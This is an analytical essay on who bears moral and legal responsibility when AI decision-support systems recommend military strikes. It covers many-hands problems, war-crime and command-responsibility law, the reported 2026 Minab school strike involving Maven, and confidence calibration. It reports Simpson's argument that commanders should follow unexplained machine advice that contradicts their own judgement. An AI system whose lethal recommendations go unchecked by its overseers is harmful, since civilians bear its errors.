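Older expert systems store knowledge as written rules, so an engineer can read and correct a faulty one. Matthias argued that people can only feed test cases to a neural network and watch what comes out. They cannot look up what the network has learned or, more importantly in his view, what it has failed to learn. A commander may see a recommendation that lists radio intercepts and vehicle tracks, with no sign that the system had no data on the clinic that opened next door last month.

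Opacity alone does not remove a commander's responsibility, because human advisers cannot reliably report their reasoning either, and commanders are still responsible when they act on staff advice. Commanders need either a way to check the conclusion or good evidence that the adviser is reliable.

Matthias argues that evidence of reliability does not help to settle who is responsible, because even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible. This seems too strict. Artillery officers know that a certain share of shells will land wide, and they are responsible for firing near a school even though they cannot know which shell will stray. A commander who uses a program with a known error rate is in the same position. The commander is responsible for taking the risk but, if the risk was reasonable, is not to blame when an error occurs.

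The difficulty is worse when nobody has measured the error rate, or when the tests took place in a desert and the war is in a city. Commanders who know this should trust the advice less. The people who fielded the system without a proper test are also partly responsible, and they may have left the project years earlier.

### Many hands

Suppose a strike hits a convoy of wedding guests. Someone labelling training images had marked a few minibuses as army trucks. A developer had lowered the threshold for flagging vehicles so that the decision-support system would not miss launchers. A contractor had connected the system to a no-strike list that was updated only once a week. An analyst with 40 nominations to review spent a minute on this one, and the commander approved it. Each of them can truthfully say that their part would have done no harm without the others.

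This is the problem of many hands. As Devitt recounts, Nissenbaum listed it in 1996 as one of four barriers to accountability in computing. The other three were bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. Sometimes investigators cannot find out who did what, and better records would help. But records cannot help when investigators already know who did what and find only small faults, none serious enough to justify blame for the deaths.

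Nyholm's comparison with supervision works less well here. De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies to him that worries about gaps remain justified when many people are involved but do not obviously collaborate. The person who labelled the minibuses and the commander who approved the strike, for example, have probably never heard of each other.

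Armies had trouble assigning responsibility before they had AI. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, with measures ranging from counselling and retraining to removal from command. The charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible, and never got an answer. Devitt cites the case as one in which people at the bottom were punished while nobody higher up took responsibility for the system they worked in. This slightly oversimplifies the case, since one of the 12 was a general, but disciplining them did not establish who was ultimately responsible.

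Schulzke is more hopeful in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. He argues that the chain of command can solve the problem even for autonomous weapons, because a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among its members. This works for the analyst and the commander in the wedding example, but not obviously for the civilians who labelled the images and set the threshold, because they are outside the chain.

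### The people who fit the system in

The contractor who chose the weekly update was an integrator, one of the people who fit a military AI system into the organisation. Most accounts of responsibility leave this group out. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) distinguishes integrators from developers, who build the system, and users, who act on its output. Integrators include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in how people work with machines. They tell developers what the users need and train users to interpret what the system displays. They may also set up the logs and the means of shutting the system down. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but targeting systems need the same work.

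In a 2025 draft of the paper, Müller and colleagues observe that after a failure people usually blame "design faults" or "user error" and forget the integrators. In one of their examples, from the Second World War, Japanese operators reused the codewords for places, which helped American codebreakers discover that the next big attack would be on Midway. That was user error in a sense, but somebody should have taught the operators to vary the words.

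Integrators are good candidates for responsibility because they are best placed to know what the system can do and what its users believe it can do. But they often lack the authority to act on what they know. A minister or general can overrule them, or dismiss those who are outside consultants, and Müller and colleagues warn that this can keep them quiet about risks. If integrators make a system too restrictive, its users may also go back to an ordinary public chatbot. An army that wants to hold integrators responsible for introducing a system safely has to give them the power to halt its introduction when they judge it unsafe.

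### Advice that is better than the commander's judgement

The bad advice discussed so far was the kind a good officer might have caught. Simpson is more interested in advice that looks wrong to a good officer but is right.

Simpson's model is the second game of Go that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo's 37th move shocked the commentators. The program estimated that a human would have played it one time in 10,000, and the European champion, Fan Hui, said people never play it because it is a bad move. Later commentary treated it as the move that won the game. Simpson calls this quality "unpredictable brilliance" and gives two reasons for it. AlphaGo had played against itself so often that it had tried moves people had dismissed. It also aimed only to win, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a 90% chance of a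 narrow win over an 89% chance of a crushing one.

He expects the same from military advice. Suppose a system recommends sending a tank into a town where any commander would send infantry, because soldiers on foot can easily destroy tanks in narrow streets. The system may have calculated that very few enemy infantry are nearby, and that a tank could dislodge the enemy from positions across the town before they are ready. The commander does not see this calculation. If she refuses, she can defend her choice by accepted military standards, but she may lose the advantage her army bought the system to gain. If she agrees and the crew dies, she can defend her choice only by citing the system's general record. She cannot assess the plan itself because it contradicts the principles she would use to assess it.

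Simpson concludes that responsibility shifts from commanders towards the institutions that authorise and regulate these systems. A commander who follows the guidance on using the system is not to blame for the results. She also cannot claim praise for them, and Simpson foresees a "post-heroic era" in which no general will be admired as Napoleon was. He extends the conclusion to advice that looks ordinary, because establishing the system's reliability was never primarily her job. In his view, some person or organisation is always responsible for a death, but there may be nobody to blame when the expected good outweighs the harm to innocent people. For autonomous weapons, he adds that the risk to civilians must be lower than it would be without the weapon, and as low as technology allows.

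Simpson also answers an objection from medicine. Some ethicists think that doctors should not simply follow a more accurate program, because patients have an interest in understanding and sharing the decision. Simpson replies that soldiers accepted a duty to obey and a high level of risk when they joined. He concludes that their commanders cannot accept a worse outcome to get a better explanation, and have a duty to follow the system if the army knows that it does better. This argument relies on the soldiers' consent, and civilians near the target never consented, although Simpson says that commanders must minimise the risk to them as well.

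The larger problem is how an army would know that the system does better. Go has fixed rules and a final score, and a later version of AlphaGo played 4.9 million games against itself, but nobody can fight the same battle twice. Simpson himself says that people cannot know, before or afterwards, whether a surprising plan carried less risk than a conventional one, and that training cannot fully test a system because a real enemy adapts. So the office that approved the system does not know how well the system will do against a particular enemy in a particular month. The commander may know more, for instance that the enemy changed its tactics last week.

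His argument therefore supports a smaller shift than the one he describes. Testers and procurement officials should answer for what they could have found out, and commanders for warning signs that only they could see. The brilliance of a machine's advice also matters less to the legal questions, because a commander who cannot understand why a tank should take a certain street can still ask who lives there.

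### Denying the gap, filling it, or accepting it

Some philosophers think there is no responsibility gap to worry about. In Danaher's summary, Daniel Tigard argues that if people can trace the harm back to a human, that human is responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target of blame, Tigard thinks it is a mistake to demand a culprit. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* also rejects Sparrow's argument and finds nothing wrong in principle with autonomous weapons.

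Tigard is right that a terrible outcome does not always have a culprit. But *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* points out that being hit by a drone differs from being struck by lightning because somebody chose to fly the drone. Likewise, even if nobody can trace a targeting system's error, somebody decided to use software that makes errors, and the victims' families can reasonably ask that person why.

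Others would fill the gap by assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong. Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, proposes that institutions distribute responsibility much as they distribute income and taxes. He treats accountability as a set of burdens that can fall on different people. For example, the company that designed a system might have to compensate victims, while the commander who used it loses a promotion and others face criminal charges. To find a fair division, he follows the political philosopher John Rawls in asking what rules people would choose if they did not know which position they would hold. Someone who expects to be an executive may want rules that protect executives, but if they could turn out to be either the executive or the young lieutenant with the drone, they will want both to answer for something.

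Smith, of the US Naval Academy, has seen the computer simulations that defence consultants use to compare tactics and that indirectly influence what the military buys. The simulations included no civilians. An inquiry that looked only at the lieutenant would not discover this omission.

His proposal is about autonomous weapons, but it may suit advisory systems even better, because more people have definite tasks in the process. If an official has a duty to test a system in cities, an inquiry can fault that official for skipping the test. The scheme cannot make people blameworthy if they did their jobs properly. An army could not solve that problem by having one senior officer accept responsibility in advance for everything a system recommends. The families would have someone to question, but the officer would have no more control than before, which was Sparrow's complaint. Matthias has meanwhile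 turned his attention to power, and told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option violates a serious obligation, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two patients who need it. People may pretend the choice was not tragic, pass it to somebody else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it to another person only moves the burden, but a machine might spare everyone. Danaher claims this only for some cases and admits that some machines make the burden worse.

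The argument for sparing decision-makers guilt is humane in hospitals but much weaker for air strikes, where the people spared guilt are not the people being bombed, and where reluctance to bear that guilt may be one of the things that restrains commanders. Armies can accept that nobody is to blame when a careful decision goes wrong, as they always have. But they have no good reason to accept that nobody has to explain the decision, because they can assign that duty beforehand.

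### When blame falls on the nearest person

Investigators under pressure may also be too quick to blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people blame a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

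One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A pipe that had been clogging for weeks had set off the accident, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the attention to their mistakes hid everyone else's. Officers whose screens show a confidence score but not the age of the satellite image are in much the same position as those operators.

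Devitt applies the idea to soldiers in a chapter called "Bad, mad, and cooked". Bad apples kill civilians deliberately, and mad apples have lost the ability to make sound decisions. Cooked apples are good soldiers who take the blame after their army puts them in a position where they cannot decide well. Her main example is a civilian case from 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had turned down the safety settings because they produced too many false alarms, and had cut the crew from two people to one. Most of the blame fell on the driver, who had been on her phone.

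Devitt argues that the company expected a level of attention that, according to decades of research, people cannot sustain while monitoring a machine that rarely fails. That is fair, but the phone also matters, because a driver watching the road could have seen Herzberg. The driver can be at fault and still have taken blame that belongs to others.

Armies have a motive to keep a nominal decision-maker. Simpson notes that doing so lets them punish one person and avoid responsibility as an organisation, which he calls exploitative. Soldiers may also blame themselves, which Devitt connects to moral injury, the psychological harm people suffer when they feel their work has compromised them ethically. Palantir's 2023 marketing for a military language-model product promised a secure record of what operators did, but Devitt found no public explanation of how they could verify the model's answers.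 If operators cannot check the advice, a record of their approvals will mostly serve as evidence against them.

Devitt proposes looking for the problem before a system goes into service. Researchers would review with operators the decisions they had made using it, and ask when they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgement and capable of making the decision. The answers measure feelings, and operators may feel free even while they accept everything the system recommends. But if many say that refusing was never a real option, the army learns before anyone has died that it cannot rely on their approval to make them responsible in the way it had planned.

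## Who answers in law when advice leads to an unlawful attack

After an unlawful attack, courts can convict the person who ordered it or a superior who let it happen. The state can owe compensation, and victims can sometimes sue a company. Nobody designed these forms of liability for machine advice, and a wrong recommendation creates a different problem for each.

### The person who gave the order

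A war crime consists of a prohibited act and a mental element, the state of mind that makes the act criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. To convict someone of attacking civilian objects, prosecutors must prove that the accused meant to direct the attack at something civilian, so intending to hit a building that turned out to be civilian is not enough.

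Suppose a system labels a clinic as a missile store, and a commander believes the label and orders an air strike. The defence would run as follows:

1. She intended to hit that building.
2. She believed it held missiles, so she did not intend to hit a civilian object.
3. Under Article 32 of the statute, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the mental element, and this one does.
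4. So she is not guilty of this crime, however many patients died.

A commander's mistaken belief protects her even if it was careless or unreasonable, provided she sincerely held it. Judges may doubt, however, that anyone sincerely held a very foolish belief. Machine advice makes sincerity easier to prove, because she can point to what was on the screen when she gave the order.

The crime of launching a disproportionate attack has a similar weakness, because the accused must have known that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. If the software predicted two deaths and the strike killed 40, the prediction would support the commander's claim that she did not know. A prediction of 40 deaths would be evidence that she did know, if she went ahead to destroy a single truck.

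Some tribunals have accepted less than intent. Additional Protocol I treats certain attacks on civilians as grave breaches if the attacker acts "wilfully". In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that acting wilfully includes recklessness, which involves awareness of the risk, but not negligence. The case was against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. But ICC judges have mostly refused to read recklessness into the Rome Statute's general rule.

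The choice of standard matters a great deal for a commander who relies on software. An officer who knows that a program often mistakes converted barracks for ones still in military use, and approves the targets it nominates without checking them, could be reckless, while one who has never asked about the error rate is probably only negligent. Both standards therefore give officers a reason not to find out how often their software is wrong, unless another rule requires them to.

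Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, points to Article 92 of the American Uniform Code of Military Justice, which makes dereliction of duty a crime. Prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. A court can infer that knowledge from the position the accused held. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone meant to hit civilians. But dereliction is a much less serious offence than a war crime, and on Just Security's reading it covers only people in uniform, not civilian analysts or contractors.

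### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. For military commanders, Article 28 of the Rome Statute requires that:

- the accused had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces;
- those forces committed a crime that the court can try, as a result of the accused's failure to control them properly;
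- the accused knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or were about to;
- the accused did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities.

Just Security gives a stricter test, under which the superior must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but the statute applies that test only to civilian superiors, such as a defence minister. For a general, "should have known" is enough, a standard close to negligence. Even this lower standard does not remove the problem of intent, because the general's subordinates must still have committed a crime.

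Software cannot take the place of those subordinates. The ICC can try only human beings, and a program's errors are not crimes because it has no intent or knowledge in the legal sense. Referring a program to a prosecutor would therefore make no sense. A commander can prevent further errors by switching it off, but Article 28 covers the failure to control people, and neglecting to switch off a program is a failure to manage equipment.

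Prosecutors could look instead at the analyst who passed the program's nomination up the chain. But if the analyst honestly believed the nomination, there was no crime at that level either, so the commander has no crime to answer for under Article 28. Everyone from the analyst to the general can avoid liability because of the same honest mistake.

The doctrine still covers what people do with the system. Suppose a targeting team approves nominations it knows are unreliable. A tribunal that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt could treat the resulting attacks on civilians as crimes, and a general who had read complaints about the team and done nothing could then be liable.

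### When relying on a system is unreasonable

An attack can be unlawful even if nobody committed a crime. Lawyers usually judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the needless devastation of northern Norway. He had wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him, and the judges found that he could honestly have drawn that conclusion from what he knew. The Galić judgment set a slightly stricter standard, that of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes reasonable use of the available information.

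Under this standard, a commander may act on a program's output. Reliance becomes unreasonable when the commander has reason to doubt the output and could feasibly check it, but does not. The reason might be that nobody tested the system on this kind of target, or that a drone operator watching the building reports something different. Whether a check is feasible depends heavily on time. A ship's officer with two minutes before a missile arrives may act on a doubtful classification, but acting on an equally doubtful one would be indefensible for a warehouse that has been on a target list since the spring. Just Security argues that the duty to do everything feasible requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data.

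One weakness of the standard is that it depends on what competent officers normally do. If everyone in a headquarters accepts nominations after a glance, doing so starts to look reasonable. Written guidance on what to check would make it harder to argue that a glance is enough. The standard could also come to count against officers who refuse good software. If a tool estimates civilian casualties much better than staff officers can, a commander who doesn't use it may have to explain why.

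The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that lawyers can be reluctant to blame those who act on someone else's error. American aircraft killed three people there because the CIA had given the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought that the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information. Commanders could make much the same argument about a decision-support program that one office bought, another tested and a third supplied with data.

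### The state, and "war torts"

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even when fault is divided among so many people that none can be convicted. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the general rules in 2001. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Its army, intelligence agencies and procurement offices are all organs of the state, so a claimant does not have to show which of them knew what. The state can be responsible even if nobody intended harm, unless the obligation it breached requires intent. A state that commits a wrongful act owes full reparation.

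There must still be a breach, and it is arguable whether an honest mistake is one. Just Security treats distinction as an objective obligation, so the target must really be military. But it notes that the United States considers the obligation satisfied if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful. On the American view, a state whose officers reasonably relied on a wrong recommendation has not broken the rule. A claimant would then have to show a separate breach, namely a failure to take precautions such as checking the target.

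Getting the state to pay is harder. It owes reparation mainly to the other state, and victims' families can seldom bring the claim themselves. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, which can hear a dispute only if both states have consented in some form. To show consent, Iran relied partly on a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries. The United States settled in 1996 and paid $61.8 million for the families without admitting liability. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2018.

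Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, has proposed a remedy she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer pays compensation rather than going to prison. Crootof's first article on the idea, in 2016, dealt with autonomous weapons that might seriously violate the law without anyone intending it. She argued that the state using them should be liable whether or not anyone was at fault. Her second article, in 2022, widened the proposal to cover civilian harm from both lawful and unlawful acts in war, whatever the technology.

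The wider version suits decision-support systems better because it applies whether the machine, the commander or both made the mistake. Families would not have to prove that someone relied unreasonably on the system, which they could rarely do without classified records. Defence ministries would also have a financial reason to buy software that makes fewer errors.

States would have to agree to pay this compensation, and those that do most of the bombing have the least reason to agree. A rich state might also treat compensation as the price of killing civilians, but at present an attacker owes nothing for a lawful strike that kills civilians, and any payment is voluntary. More seriously, a state can pay without finding out what went wrong. A ministry could pay every claim and keep using the same faulty database, unless the claims became expensive enough for someone to investigate.

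### Suppliers

The ICC cannot try companies. Under the Rome Statute, an executive is guilty of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and selling a targeting system to an army falls far short of that. Victims would usually have to sue for damages in a national court. In the United States, they would face two obstacles.

The US Supreme Court established a defence for military contractors in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine pilot drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers that it alone knew about. This defence fits learning software rather badly, because the government can specify an overall error rate but not what the program should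 conclude about each building. A company that hid a known flaw would lose the defence.

The other obstacle, immunity, is harder to get around. The US government has kept its immunity from claims that arise from combat in wartime, and courts have extended similar protection to its contractors. Relatives of people who died on the Iranian airliner sued the makers of Aegis, the system that tracked aircraft and controlled weapons aboard the Vincennes, alleging that its design was defective. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It made no difference that the passengers were civilians and that the crew had fired by mistake. Lawyers have since argued over the limits of this protection, for instance where a contractor broke the military's instructions.

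There are sensible reasons for shielding suppliers. A judge who tried a design claim might have to second-guess battlefield decisions, and companies would add the cost of lawsuits to their prices. But the government is immune too, so victims may have nobody to sue. Shielding suppliers also weakens any incentive to add safeguards that the customer did not order. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, on the strike in Minab. Lewis says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm and so don't get them.

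### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab during morning lessons. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) also gives independent investigators' count of 157 dead, including 123 children. According to Just Security, three missiles struck the compound. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile hit that room.

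The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, but there is little doubt that its forces fired. A preliminary American military inquiry found US forces likely responsible, and no other country in the war is known to use Tomahawks. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told a congressional committee in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

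The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016, and that the school later had its own entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. Just Security reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up coordinates from that entry without checking it against recent images.

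Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The sources believed this led directly to the Minab school strike. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying one of its targets as a school.

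The military used Maven to help plan the opening bombardment, whose targets included the school, but accounts of the software's part in this mistake conflict. O'Connor cites press reports, based on US officials, that list over-reliance on AI among the causes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the attack, and could have requested a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images if something had seemed odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested one. Just Security raises an intermediate possibility, that software took in the old entry and passed it on in a way that made it look more trustworthy than it was.

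Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September 2026. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time of the strike. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the midterm elections. The elections were on 3 November, and O'Connor reported on 26 November that the findings were still unpublished.

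In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission had asked US officials for information but received no reply. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission did not convict anyone.

The table shows whom each kind of claim might reach.

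| Route | Whom it might reach | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| War crime | Whoever approved the target or set the warnings aside | Proving intent, or at least awareness of the risk |
| Dereliction of duty | Uniformed personnel who should have verified the target | Tracing the failure to a particular person |
| Command responsibility | Their superiors | A subordinate must have committed a crime |
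| State responsibility | The United States | Finding a court with jurisdiction |
| War torts | The United States, even if the mistake was reasonable | States have not adopted the proposal |
| Supplier liability | Palantir and, more remotely, Anthropic | Immunity, and proving a defect that mattered |

#### Was it a crime?

Before the UN mission reported, Just Security called a war crimes conviction unlikely because nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. The mission later concluded that the United States "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). Much of this apparent disagreement comes from different standards for the mental element. Just Security applied the Rome Statute's requirement of intent and knowledge, while the mission accepted recklessness.

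Anzalone also writes that the United States "intentionally targeted" the school building. The mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had gone astray, so on its account the attackers meant to hit this building, but they may not have known children were inside. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has come closer to alleging that they knew, calling the strike a "calculated, phased assault" in a speech reported in *School strike 'calculated' assault by US*. If he were right, the Rome Statute's standard would be met, but the evidence of an outdated database entry suggests otherwise.

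The warnings matter more because, if CNN's sources are right, somebody knew that the intelligence behind some targets was years old and decided not to check it. A prosecutor would call that recklessness. The defence would answer that knowing some entries on a long list are out of date is different from knowing that a particular building may be a school. The prosecutor's case would be much stronger if an alert was attached to the entry for that building, or if the person who set the alerts aside had also seen the note about the school.

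Neither the United States nor Iran had joined the ICC when the war began. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction without joining, but that might also expose Iranian officials to prosecution, because the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity during a crackdown on protesters. An American court-martial for dereliction of duty is more realistic. It could try an officer at Central Command who skipped a required check, but probably not a civilian analyst who had left the entry unchanged for ten years.

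Superiors are harder to hold liable. If setting the alerts aside was a crime, a general who should have known about it could be liable under Article 28 for failing to stop it. Article 28 does not apply if it was only negligence. A general who personally ordered staff to skip the checks would have to answer for that order directly, so prosecutors would not need to rely on command responsibility.

#### Was the reliance reasonable?

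It is hard to see how the mistake could have been reasonable for the institution as a whole. The school could not move, and its new walls were visible in commercial satellite images. The planners were preparing the first strikes of a war that the United States started, not reacting to an attack. The Decoder mentions one inexpensive safeguard, an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps that would refer anomalies to a person. The UN mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

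An individual officer might have a better defense. Semafor notes that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new photographs would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. A lawyer reading the same entry would also have had little reason to doubt it. Someone who approved a package that appeared to have passed every check could argue, as the leaders in the Belgrade case could, that the error came from another agency, but that argument fails for anyone who saw the alerts.

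#### The United States and its suppliers

The case against the United States as a state is the most straightforward. The agency that kept the entry, the headquarters that used it and the navy that fired are all its organs, and the failure to verify is a breach whether or not Maven contributed. Iran can demand reparation on behalf of the victims, but it can no longer invoke the treaty it partly relied on after 1988, and the two countries are still fighting. A payment might come years from now as part of a settlement, as it did for the airliner. Under Crootof's proposal, the United States would owe the families compensation even if the mistake had been reasonable.

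The families would have much less chance against Palantir. In *Koohi*, the court dismissed the same kind of claim, which alleged a defect in a system that helped American forces choose targets in the Gulf, without deciding whether the defect existed. The families would also have to show that the software contributed to the mistake. Anthropic's connection is less direct, because its model was a component of another company's product.

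The reported alerts could help a supplier if its software produced them. An alert to recheck old intelligence would have been the right advice, and the people who overrode it would have to explain why. But if the supplier let users dismiss the alert with a click and did not record who had done so, it would have made that explanation harder to get.

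## What it means for a system to assess risk

The alerts that officials reportedly ignored before the Minab strike were a simple form of risk assessment. They marked some intelligence as old, but included no estimate of how likely it was to be wrong or how many people would die if it was. The risk condition requires a system to provide both estimates, among other things.

Suppose a program recommends an air strike on a building that a database lists as a weapons store. Assessing the risk takes four abilities:

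- Estimating a probability: how likely is it that the building really holds weapons?
- Estimating the harm: how many civilians would the strike kill if it does, and how many if it doesn't?
- Recognising when these estimates are unreliable: is the latest image two years old, or half covered by cloud?
- Giving the harm its proper weight: how much should those deaths count against the value of destroying the weapons?

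A system can estimate the probability and severity of harm without being able to recognise when its estimates are unreliable or give harm appropriate weight, and it can have either of those other abilities alone. A formula for blast damage, for example, may predict casualties well, but it doesn't assess whether the target is the right one. Engineers can test estimates of probability and harm by comparing them with what happened. They can test whether a system recognises its own unreliability by checking that its confidence falls when its errors rise. They can't test the weight it gives to harm in this way, because no outcome can show how much weight a death should have.

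### Whether stated confidence matches the results

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the claims it makes at 90% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of many claims together. A single bad strike cannot show that 90% was the wrong figure, because even a calibrated system gets one in ten of these claims wrong.

Two measures are common. The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

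Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of claims, p is the stated probability that a claim is true, o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, and Σ is the sum over all claims. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) also uses this form, in which 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible score. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily. A false claim at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while a false claim at 60% adds 0.36.

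Expected calibration error looks at confidence more directly. Engineers sort the claims into bins by stated confidence, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

Expected calibration error = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

The sum now runs over the bins, n is the number of claims in a bin, a is the share of them that were correct, and c is their average stated confidence. For high-risk uses, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) also suggests looking at the largest gap between a and c in any bin, because the average gap can be small even when one bin has a large gap.

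To illustrate the harm miscalibration can cause, suppose a program identifies 1,000 sites as military, each with 90% confidence, and an army strikes them all. The strikes kill eight civilians at each wrongly identified site, everyone who was there, and no civilians elsewhere.

| | Program is calibrated | Only 75% of identifications are right |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the screen | 90% | 90% |
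| Wrongly chosen sites | 100 | 250 |
| Civilian deaths | 800 | 2,000 |
| Expected civilian deaths per strike | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The commander sees the same number in both cases. A commander who would accept an expected 0.8 deaths per strike, but not 2.0, would approve strikes they would have refused if shown the accurate figure of 75%. Underestimating the harm at each wrong site would make the expected death toll even more inaccurate. If 20 people were at each wrong site instead of eight, the second program's strikes would kill an average of five civilians each.

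Correcting the stated confidence to 75% would reduce the calibration error to zero and let the commander know how many misidentifications to expect, but it would not prevent any of them. If 30% of the trucks in a district are military, a program that gives every truck a 30% chance of being military is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling military trucks from civilian ones. Overconfidence about farm vehicles, for example, can also cancel out underconfidence about tanks in the overall calibration error.

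All these measures depend on knowing what was at the site, and in war this information is often missing. In 2017 the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal reported in The New York Times Magazine on their visits to the sites of air strikes in northern Iraq. They found that about one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the American-led coalition had acknowledged. A program trained on the coalition's own records would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk to civilians.

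### When a system should decline to answer

A system can also abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to a person when its confidence is below a set threshold. Raising the threshold should leave fewer errors among the answers but give people more work. Abstention helps only if the system is less confident when it is wrong. In the example above, a threshold of 80% would let through all 1,000 identifications, including the 250 errors, and a threshold of 95% would block them all, including the 750 correct ones.

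#### Unfamiliar data

A system's confidence is least reliable when the data it is given differ from its training data. For a long time, most researchers avoided this problem by testing calibration on data similar to the training data, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025).

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested how well 16 image models, many of them built for satellite pictures, classified aerial and satellite scenes. They used clear images first, then the same scenes with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. On clear images the models were right 84% of the time on average, with a calibration error of about 0.04. Accuracy fell to 34% at the middle level of cloud and to 15% at the highest, where cloud covered the whole picture. A human analyst might not have recognised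 those scenes either, but would surely have noticed the cloud. The models' confidence fell much less than their accuracy, and calibration errors at the highest level ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, almost all of it overconfidence.

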